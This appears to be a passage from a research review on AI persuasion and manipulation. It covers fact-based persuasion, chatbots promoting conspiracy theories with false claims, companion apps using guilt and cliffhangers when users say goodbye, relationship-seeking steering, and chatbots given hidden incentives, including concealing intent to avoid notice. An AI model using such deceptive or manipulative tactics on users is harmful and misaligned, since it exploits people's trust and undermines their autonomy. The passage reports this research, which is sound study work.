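Providing facts and evidence was the most successful strategy, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be persuasive. Deep canvassing and moral reframing were less persuasive than the plain instruction. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Personalisation, which many had feared would be the main danger, added less than half a point on average.

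Deep canvassing relies more on sympathetic listening than the other strategies do, so its poor results are some evidence that adding empathy doesn't help. However, a model that spends its turns listening and telling stories has less room for facts. The result may therefore show only that facts persuade better than the listening and stories that replaced them, not that empathy adds nothing to facts. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that such strategies may work better for people than for machines, for example because people see AI as less empathic. Another possible reason is that a chatbot has to make up any personal experience it shares.

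Their study also compared two ways of training a model to persuade. The first, fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations and produced no significant gain. The second used a reward model, a separate model trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. For open models from Meta's Llama family, this added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3, and it made the small Llama-3.1-8B at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the commercial models, the gain was about 0.6 points.

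The reward model also made the Llama models use more factual claims, but only about 1.15 more per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for roughly 0.35 of the 2.3 points. The 0.3 comes from comparing strategies and may not apply exactly here, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the reward model was also selecting for something else, perhaps better arguments, clearer writing or a more sympathetic tone. The number of claims was still an important factor, explaining 44% of the differences in persuasion across all the experimental conditions.

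### AI against expert persuaders

If people are persuaded mostly by facts, AI should have an advantage over human persuaders, because it can produce relevant facts on nearly any subject faster than anyone can type. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again.

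The AI moved opinions about 13 points more than a non-political chat did. Randomly chosen members of the public managed 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament 7.2. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, reached only 8.3, although they had helped choose the issues and had spent about eight paid hours researching them. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their score rose to 9.7, an improvement too small to rule out chance.

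The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. With the limits in place, the AI did as well as the coached debaters, give or take about 1.7 points, and its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

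Slowing the AI down changed more than the facts it gave. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, and their sense of being understood fell by 6.8 points. That last drop is smaller but not trivial, and this comparison can't show how much it contributed. A better argument for the information account comes from comparing people and AI at the same number of claims. If the AI's manner made it more persuasive, it should still have had an advantage. It had no detectable advantage, and the estimated difference was under one point when the researchers left out the slowed-down AI.

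The human persuaders' own reports are consistent with this view. They reported relying more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

The findings on the number of claims appear to conflict. In the conspiracy study, the AI with short replies made about a third fewer claims and was no less persuasive, and Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion depends on finding the right counterevidence, not on the amount. In the contest with experts, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well across 13 groups and conditions. Diminishing returns might explain both results. Hackenburg and colleagues plot claims on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same, so a fall from 26 claims to 18 is only about a third as large as one from 37 to 12. The effect of the smaller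 fall could easily go unnoticed in a study of a few hundred people. Another possibility is that a speaker who makes more claims is more likely to hit on the one that matters to a particular listener.

### How much warmth could still be adding

Persuasion can have a large effect without warmth, but that finding doesn't show that warmth adds nothing. The first conspiracy study was likely to detect only differences of at least about 6 to 7 points between a condition and the baseline, more than half the baseline effect of 10.9 points. For the AI that only informed, whose messages were much cooler, the plausible range ran from 3.7 points less persuasive than the baseline to 4.9 points more. Warmth could therefore have supplied as much as a third of the baseline effect without the experiment detecting it.

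A gap of that size matters because the effects in the political experiments were also small. The instruction to use facts, the best of the eight strategies, beat the plain instruction by only 2.3 points. Warmth could have added as much in the conspiracy study without being detected, though the two studies measured different beliefs, so their points aren't strictly comparable.

Costello and colleagues acknowledge that smaller contributions are possible, and that they never deliberately increased rapport or varied it together with other factors. Some effects of displayed empathy may appear only in such combinations. If a sympathetic opening works by raising trust, as in Freeborn and colleagues' model, an experiment on people who already trust the speaker would show little benefit from it. In the conspiracy studies, participants who trusted AI more changed their minds more, by about 2 points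 for each step on a seven-point trust scale. The effect was still 10.7 points among those who trusted it little.

Even the least warm version of the AI had to work out what each person believed and why in order to answer them, which takes something like cognitive empathy. So the experiments separate facts from warmth, but not from understanding the user. They also measured changes of opinion in conversations between strangers, but did not measure whether people grew attached to a chatbot or talked to it longer than they meant to.

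### From opinions to actions

Most of this evidence concerns what people say they believe. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, also measured what people did. They assigned British adults to one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty, and had models try to persuade them to sign it. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter a real name and email address. In two studies with 14,779 people, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

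The facts-and-evidence strategy was again the best at changing opinions. In the first study it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for other prompts. But it didn't raise signatures more than the other prompts did (12 percentage points against 13). In the second study it raised signatures by 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies raised them the most (23.7 points), followed by helping people plan how they would act (21.2) and building up from small commitments to larger ones (20.6).

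Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between how much a condition changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. This is limited evidence, because one study had only 15 conditions and the other had eight, and a moderate correlation would be easy to miss with so few. The direct comparison, in which the same instruction nearly tripled the effect on opinions but did not increase the effect on behaviour, is stronger evidence.

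A likely reason is that opinions changed mostly among people who didn't support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Someone who already favours nuclear disarmament doesn't need another reason to favour it, but may need prompting to sign.

This weakens the view that facts do the persuading, but it doesn't show that empathy accounts for the rest. One of the eight strategies tried to stir up emotion, and it got more signatures than the facts did, but so did every other strategy, and the differences were fairly small. None of the eight consisted of expressing understanding of the user. A chatbot's technique may matter less than getting someone to spend several minutes on a cause and then asking them to act.

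The donation experiment in the contest with experts is harder to interpret. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6. The researchers had told the AI to use concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which may explain its larger effect. But participants also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on empathy, stirring their emotions, helping them plan to give and every other quality measured. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who feel convinced may rate a speaker highly on everything. Because the experiment tested only one strategy for the AI, it can't show which of these qualities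 raised donations.

Not all of the effects lasted. About four and a half months later, participants had a new £1 to give, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. The AI's effect on political opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the conspiracy study, by contrast, belief had not recovered after two months, although that follow-up came sooner. Political opinions may also face more competing messages than beliefs about the moon landing do.

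### Persuasive facts may be false

People respond to what looks like a fact to them, whether or not it is true, so even if facts do the persuading, chatbots may change minds by misinforming people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue either against it or for it, with permission to lie. The first experiment used a version without the usual safeguards, which lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The standard version promoted the theories about as readily and nearly as effectively.

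About a quarter of the unsafeguarded model's checkable claims for the theories were plainly false. Participants still thought it gave stronger arguments and more new information than the model that argued against the theories, and they found it more collaborative. That may be partly because it was telling them that something they half believed was true. The truth did have some advantage, since arguments against the theories moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favour.

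In the contest with experts, participants also seemed largely unable to tell which claims were accurate. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

Training and prompting models to persuade can make them less accurate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political opinions, 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model made the Llama models more persuasive but slightly less accurate, while fine-tuning on successful conversations made them more accurate but no more persuasive. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every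 setting chosen for persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than what makes the models persuasive. When the same researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. There are also true things to say on both sides of most political issues, so a speaker gains less by lying about them than by lying to argue that the moon landing was faked.

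In a better test within the conspiracy theory experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Its arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but its arguments for them raised belief by only 4.6 points, down from 11.9 without that instruction. This is close to the experiment that Klenk's account of manipulation suggested. With permission to lie, GPT-4o argued for false theories as readily as it argued against them, so its success at changing minds did not show that it had given people good reasons. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

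## The view that displayed empathy is itself a means of influence

A chatbot's sympathetic manner might do little to change people's opinions about tax policy or the moon landing, but still affect whether they keep talking to it, confide in it, come to rely on it or give money when it asks.

The petition experiments are compatible with this view. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how much they had learned from the AI. Across the 15 conditions of the first study, the answers correlated strongly with the change in opinions (r = 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match) but had no clear relation to how many people signed (r = −0.15). Sympathy is one possible reason people signed, because it seems to create closeness. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports on research in which people formed social connections with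 chatbots that replied warmly, mainly because they felt understood and validated. It is harder to show that this closeness changes what people do.

### Replies to a goodbye

People sometimes say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. De Freitas and colleagues searched real conversations for 60 common farewell phrases, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found a goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness app. The share was more than half in the conversations with the most messages. A goodbye signals that a user is about to leave, and a company that earns money from advertisements, subscriptions or in-app purchases has a reason to use that moment.

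In the audit of companion apps, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with an app and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the app's reply and judged whether it was emotionally manipulative. The audit covered 200 replies from each of six apps. The manipulative share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. The well-known figure of 37% therefore covers only the 1,000 replies from the other five apps. Across all 1,200, it would be 31%.

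The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The most common was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon (34%). Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%) or hinted at something the user would miss (16%). In 13%, the chatbot wrote as if it could physically stop the user from leaving, and in 3% it ignored the goodbye. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics. Character.ai made a similar appeal outside the chat, according to Neuroscience News, with a pop-up warning users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love we shared".

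The replies came after only four exchanges, so they can't be a response to a long relationship. Their source is less clear. On Character.ai, users write many of the characters, so some of the clinginess may reflect a user's idea of romance and not the company's policy. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether training, developers' instructions or something else produced the replies. Flourish shows that an app can do without them, but unlike the other apps, it focuses on mental health, belongs to a public benefit corporation, and had no advertisements or paid extras at the time. Any of these differences might explain why it produced no such replies.

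### Why people stayed

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4. Participants then sent a goodbye, received one of six replies, and could end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes. They didn't know they would earn anything for the extra time. In a separate study, 1,137 people only read a goodbye and a reply, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

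| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent | Readers' intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Has "one more thing" to say first | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

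All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The paper's headline figure, a boost of up to 14 times, is the increase in messages after the most effective reply. The multiple is large because the baseline was only a quarter of a message per person. The best tactic added between three and four messages and about 80 seconds.

That tactic displayed hardly any feeling. Announcing "one more thing" and then withholding it is a cliffhanger, like the end of a television episode. The most pleading reply, "I exist solely for you", kept people for an extra 26 seconds, the least of the five, and made readers much more inclined to abandon the app. If a show of emotion kept people in the conversation, the order should have been closer to the reverse.

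Participants also reported how they had felt just after Jessie's reply, and the researchers tested whether those feelings statistically explained the extra engagement. Curiosity partly explained the cliffhanger's effect. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words in all five conditions, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a short retort and leaving. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the extra engagement. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the cliffhanger worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of chat, so it doesn't seem to need much rapport. Curiosity averaged about 68 out of 100 with the cliffhanger and 51 without it, while enjoyment stayed at about 57 either way.

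People's replies fit the empathy view better. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which someone wrote back after a manipulative message. About 43% of them answered politely, and the share was above half for "You're leaving already?" and "I exist solely for you". One participant who had already said they were leaving told the chatbot to take care of itself too. People can know that a program has no feelings to hurt and still follow the manners they learned for dealing with each other. Good manners may also explain why guilt made no difference, since someone can apologise for leaving a party early without feeling guilty.

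Few participants stayed out of politeness, however. Three quarters restated that they were leaving, so much of the extra engagement consisted of repeated goodbyes. The study had also told participants to say goodbye, so they hadn't chosen to leave, and they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. A plea to stay might have a much stronger effect on someone who has confided in the same companion every night for a year.

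A more basic problem with using these results as evidence about empathy is that "Please don't leave" expresses the chatbot's supposed needs, not understanding of the user or care for them. The most caring of the six replies was the neutral one, in which Jessie said goodbye and wished the user a calm and peaceful day, and people left soonest after reading it. The experiments are good evidence that emotional appeals and cliffhangers can delay a departure. They provide little evidence about displayed empathy in the stricter sense, beyond showing that a kind reply can let people leave.

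### Relationship-seeking as a dose

A conversation of a few minutes with a stranger also can't show how a warm manner affects people over several weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a study led by Hannah Kirk, followed people for a month and varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with them. The researchers treated that strength as a dose, much as in a drug trial.

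They controlled the dose with a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to the output of one of the model's layers as it processes text. To make one, they first had several models write thousands of example conversations, each with one reply in which the chatbot sought a relationship with the user and one in which it avoided doing so. If a user asked for help with a job application, for instance, the chatbot might say how excited it was for them in the first reply and only offer a draft in the second.

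The researchers then took the open model Llama-3.1-70B and trained a vector v for one of its middle layers. If h is the layer's normal activity and P is the probability that the model gives a certain reply, the effect of adding the vector is

D(v) = log [P(seeking | h + v) / P(seeking | h)] − log [P(avoiding | h + v) / P(avoiding | h)].

The first term is how much the vector raises the chance of the relationship-seeking reply, and the second is how much it raises the chance of the other one. Training adjusts v to make D(v) large and D(−v) small, so that subtracting the vector has the opposite effect from adding it. The model's own parameters don't change. During a conversation, the researchers replace h with h + λv, where λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it is very warm and sociable, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

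Users can undo an instruction such as "be warm", although writing one would have been simpler than steering the model. When the researchers simulated users who asked the model to change its manner halfway through, models that relied on instructions drifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models drifted by less than a quarter of a point. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

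In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each received one of five doses and talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and the rest government policy. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later, for a total of 3,534 participants.

### Liking it less and missing it more

Participants rated the relationship-seeking models 7.4 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, and 5.4 points more likeable, but no more helpful. The ratings peaked at λ = 0.5 and fell at λ = 1. The researchers compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human, and suggest that heavy displays of emotion or claims of lived experience put users off. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025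 on the λ scale. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.28, which is warmer than neutral and not far below the level participants rated highest.

In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. People had come to find the warm models slightly less engaging and the cold ones more so. To measure separation distress, participants rated each Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Sadness was 6 points higher on average with the relationship-seeking models, and it rose over the month for everyone, somewhat faster with the warmer models. Over the same period, people felt less and less understood.

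Kirk's team interprets this using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. The two normally occur together, but a dependent person can keep wanting something after the pleasure has faded. This reading is reasonable, though not the only one. The rise in sadness came mostly from the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. Some may have been sorry that the whole study was ending, since 93% said they had enjoyed it.

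The warm manner raised people's comfort with sharing personal information by only 2.5 points and their reliance on the model by only 2.7. The topic mattered about three times as much. People who discussed emotional matters scored 6.7 points higher on comfort with sharing and 8.6 higher on reliance than those who discussed policy. A chatbot may therefore gain more influence over someone's life because they talk to it about emotional matters, such as their marriage, than because it responds warmly.

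Warmth had a larger effect on how people thought of the model. Relationship-seeking moved their view of it 14.5 points along a scale from "tool" to "friend", though the average stayed nearer to "tool". It also raised their stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by 5.8 points, an effect that didn't appear after a single session. Warmth therefore influenced people's intentions, and possibly their behaviour, without any argument for companionship.

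A month with a relationship-seeking model made no measurable difference to people's emotional health. The estimate was 0.00 standard deviations, with a range of −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but very small effects. Social health didn't measurably change either. If people had benefited, their growing wish for company might not be a concern. Mood just after a conversation was 2.5 points better with the warm models, but that advantage also shrank over time. Studies of existing companion users can find different results. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports gains for mental health alongside harm to people's relationships with other people.

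The trial is the best evidence that a chatbot's manner affects people over time, but it varied more than displayed empathy. The vector also controlled humour, self-disclosure and claims of lived experience, and it changed how sycophantic the model was, as training a model to be warm also tends to do. On a standard test, the share of sycophantic answers rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, though the trial used a narrower range of λ. Some participants may have missed the companion because it seemed to care about them, and others because it agreed with them.

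The researchers also collected data on persuasion. Each week, participants discussed a moral dilemma with the model, and in another task they talked with it about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. The results, which the team kept for a separate paper, could show whether people are also more easily persuaded by a chatbot they would miss.

### Giving more to a chatbot they trusted less

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, found a hint that people give less to a chatbot they trust, the opposite of what should happen if displayed empathy works by building trust. GPT-4o spent three minutes asking each of 360 people in Britain and the European Union to support a fictional wildlife charity. Participants then decided how much of an imaginary €10 to donate. The chatbot's eight versions combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive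 style, and emotional or rational appeals.

The researchers told the pessimistic versions never to mention hope and to dwell on loss and death. People trusted these versions less, thought them less competent, and felt worse after talking to them, but tended to donate more. Genç and colleagues suggest that people may have given to relieve the bad mood, which psychologists call negative-state relief. If so, a chatbot could raise money by making people miserable, without winning their trust or seeming to care about them.

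The evidence for this is weak. The effect of pessimism on donations was very small and only borderline significant (p = .05), and the overall difference among the eight versions was not significant (p = .07). If three independent traits have no real effect, there is still about a 14% chance that at least one reaches p = .05. The money was also imaginary, so being generous cost participants nothing.

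The comparison between emotional and rational appeals is more relevant to empathy, and the study found no detectable difference in donations between the two. That result isn't decisive either, because people often failed to recognise the style. In a separate check, fewer than half of those who talked to a pessimistic, rational version identified it as rational.

Participants gave about €1 more for each point of closeness they felt to the chatbot on a seven-point scale, and €1.89 more for each point of empathy they felt for the cause. These results may not support the empathy view, because people answered the questions after they had donated, and someone who has just given €8 to displaced animals is likely to report caring about them. None of the eight styles detectably changed how much empathy people felt for the cause.

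### Attachment, addiction or neither

How much a caring manner could influence people in the long run depends partly on what sort of bond they form with a chatbot, and psychologists disagree about that. In psychology, attachment means more than fondness, and the standard example is a small child's bond with a parent, whom the child seeks out for comfort and misses badly when they are apart. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a critical review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers accept that people can form bonds that matter to them, but conclude that the studies fall short of showing true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, and that people's involvement varies widely.

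PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes a study of users' own accounts, in which many said that a chatbot dominated their thoughts, that they had tried and failed to quit, or that they were distressed when they couldn't use it. These all match established criteria for addiction. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some people grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. Users reacted similarly when Replika removed its erotic roleplay, which De Freitas and colleagues take as a sign of deep emotional bonds.

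These findings contradict the review less than they seem to. Most people who write about being addicted to chatbots think they have a problem, so their accounts can establish that such cases exist but not how common they are. And the review found the evidence insufficient, which doesn't mean the bonds are shallow. Sympathy also plays a smaller role in the accounts than one might expect. The most common type of addiction in the study was escapist roleplay, in which users became absorbed in fictional worlds they had created with the software. These users may have stayed for the story as much as for a companion who seemed to care.

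Kirk's trial gives a rough idea of how common milder signs are in the general population. Researchers classified participants by whether their liking for the model and their sadness at the end of each week were rising or falling. About 23% liked it less over time but missed it more. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. The figure was one more in every 11 for people who discussed their feelings with a relationship-seeking model, compared with those who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one. This pattern is far from a diagnosis, because the classification used only the direction of each trend, so even a very slight drift counted.

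The dose-response curve also fits poorly with a simple account of addiction. A larger dose of a drug usually deepens dependence, but the most relationship-seeking model produced less attachment than the moderate one. A company therefore can't keep increasing users' attachment by making a chatbot more affectionate. This is only partly reassuring, because people also found the dose with the strongest effect pleasant. Similarly, the cliffhanger in the goodbye experiments kept people longest without making them more likely to want to leave the app, although readers recognised it as manipulative when asked.

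## The view that hidden aims matter more than tone

The cliffhanger that kept people talking to Jessie contained hardly any sympathy, but it is open to the same complaint as "Please don't leave". In both cases, the company wants the user to stay and the chatbot doesn't say so. On the third view, this is the complaint that matters, because the important distinction is between a chatbot that serves the person it is talking to and one that secretly serves someone else.

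Suppose a friend kindly recommends a pension fund and gives three true reasons, and the listener later learns that the fund pays the friend a commission. The kindness and the reasons haven't changed, but the listener should now trust the recommendation less. The listener had assumed that the friend looked for the best fund, but the friend chose reasons that would sell this one. Not knowing about the commission, the listener also lost the chance to be suspicious, ask about fees or get a second opinion. In Habermas's terms, the friend's claim to sincerity was false.

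If the commission is what makes the advice objectionable, then how much of a chatbot's influence comes from empathy is the wrong question to ask. Without sympathy, a chatbot built to earn commissions would still sell the same fund using facts, while an honest chatbot would only become colder.

### Harmful and prosocial incentives

Researchers can study hidden aims by giving the same model different secret instructions. *The Hidden Puppet Master* reports an experiment called PUPPET, in which 1,035 people in Britain and the United States each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or how to deal with loneliness. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o, and rated the statement again. For the loneliness question, the statement was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support.

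GPT-4o had a harmful hidden incentive, a prosocial one or none. A harmful incentive might be to make a lonely user depend on the chatbot, while the prosocial counterpart was to support the user and protect their independence. Both kinds of incentive came with the same set of manipulative tactics, including guilt, flattery and false scarcity. In half the conditions, GPT-4o also received a profile of the participant's personality, values and goals.

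Participants' ratings changed by an average of about 16 points, counting moves in either direction. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high with the harmful incentive as with the prosocial one. Since both versions of the chatbot had the same tactics available, the aim probably explains much of this difference. However, the prosocial chatbot had no reason to push people towards the harmful belief, so the result doesn't mean that harmful aims are inherently more persuasive. No group knew the chatbot's aim, so the experiment also can't show how much concealing it contributed.

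Two trained annotators who read samples of the conversations agreed much more about the chatbot's aim than about its technique. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.80 for how strongly the chatbot pursued its hidden incentive, 0.61 for how manipulative it was, and 0.47 for which tactic each message used. The first two figures come from only 17 conversations, and the annotators presumably knew what incentive to look for. Even so, this is a practical point in favour of the view, since a rule is easier to enforce when people can agree on whether someone has broken it.

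The researchers also asked four models to predict each person's second rating from the first rating and the transcript. The correlation between predicted and actual belief shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, and GPT-4o did best. These correlations are well above chance, but even 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between people. GPT-4o's predictions were off by 14 points on average. On a measure that gives large errors more weight, its error was 20 points, against about 22 for guessing that everyone shifts by the same amount. Adding participants' personal details noticeably helped only one of the four models.

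### An aim with and without tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether psychological tactics add to the effect of a hidden aim. Each of the 233 participants worked through three imaginary problems. Some chose purchases, such as a fitness tracker, while others chose how to handle emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful fitness trackers were a probable scam, an over-featured model that exceeded the budget, and a cheap one with a costly subscription. The harmful responses to emotional difficulties were withdrawal, venting and self-blame.

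Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with one of three agents, all built on GPT-4o. The neutral agent had instructions to help and reassure the user. The second agent had a secret scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones and none for the good one. The third had the same scoring system plus a list of 11 tactics, such as guilt trips, charm and invented evidence.

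| Change in preferred option | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial, to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The tactics did not detectably increase the share of harmful choices. However, each group had only about 40 people making three decisions each, so the study could have missed an increase of around 10 percentage points. With the tactics, participants' ratings of the options shifted somewhat more in the financial problems and somewhat less in the emotional ones, but these differences could also be due to chance.

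GPT-4o may not have needed the list of tactics, because its training text contains plenty of sales talk and emotional pressure. The agent with only a hidden aim also had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and weak points before replying, which is cognitive empathy used to pursue that aim. The study therefore shows that a model can manipulate users without being given a list of tactics, but it does not show that a model can do so without understanding them.

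The experiment also did not vary warmth, but it does show that an agent told to be reassuring led to far fewer bad choices when it had no hidden aim. Most participants called the manipulative agents helpful. In the financial problems, 13% of those who talked to the agent with only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 29% of those whose agent also had the tactics. In the emotional problems, the figures were 8% and 10%.

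### When the aim is in the open

Neither experiment had a group that knew about the aim, so their results can't separate the effect of having an aim from the effect of hiding it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) separated the two in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or one of five chatbots, and randomly made one in five books sponsored.

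When the chatbot only listed sponsored books first and described every book neutrally, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored one. This rose to 61.2% when it was instructed to persuade them. Warning participants and labelling the books "Sponsored" lowered the share to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to conceal its intent lowered the share much further, to 40.7%, because the chatbot limited its persuasion to avoid notice. Only 14.6% of people in that group reported any bias.

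The aim had a large effect, but hiding it made the chatbot less persuasive. The label's weak effect counts against the view that the harm lies mainly in secrecy. If people had been relying on the chatbot's impartiality, as the listener relied on the friend with the pension fund, the label should have made them much more cautious. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label without connecting it to the arguments they were reading.

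Warning people that a speaker is biased against them may work better than a "sponsored" label, which only tells shoppers that somebody has paid. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that ChatGPT was biased against them made it less persuasive.

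### Eight weeks of covert argument

The largest test of a concealed aim found a very small effect. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot argued for eight weeks against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an unmodified version, and some ended the study with one conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their opinion.

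The eight weeks shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the eight weeks would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the single conversation by about 21. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, although the effect on the full opinion scale was narrowly statistically significant.

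One reason is that people rarely gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested questions to encourage it. But even among people who received at least one covert argument because of the instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, so rarity isn't the whole explanation. The arguments were also short. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

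A side experiment suggests that a covert instruction works better when the conversation is about the subject the instruction targets. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot and secretly instructed some versions of it to present social media favourably. Views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

This helps explain why a hidden aim worked so much better in the bookshop. Everyone there had come for a recommendation, so every conversation gave the chatbot a chance to promote its sponsor. A chatbot with a political aim can act on it only when politics comes up. Hidden aims are probably most effective when users ask for advice about what the sponsor sells. They may also work well in companion apps, because an app meant to prolong conversations can try to do so in any message.

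The covert version's aim wasn't completely hidden either. People who used it rated it about 0.13 points more biased on a five-point scale, and more likely to be trying to persuade them by about the same amount. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it after the study, though they had used and trusted it about as much as the others.

These results count against the idea that concealment makes influence stronger, but concealment could still make it wrong. A secret attempt to change someone's vote is objectionable even if it usually fails. The third view therefore explains what users can fairly complain about more convincingly than it explains what changes their minds.

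### Whose aim it is

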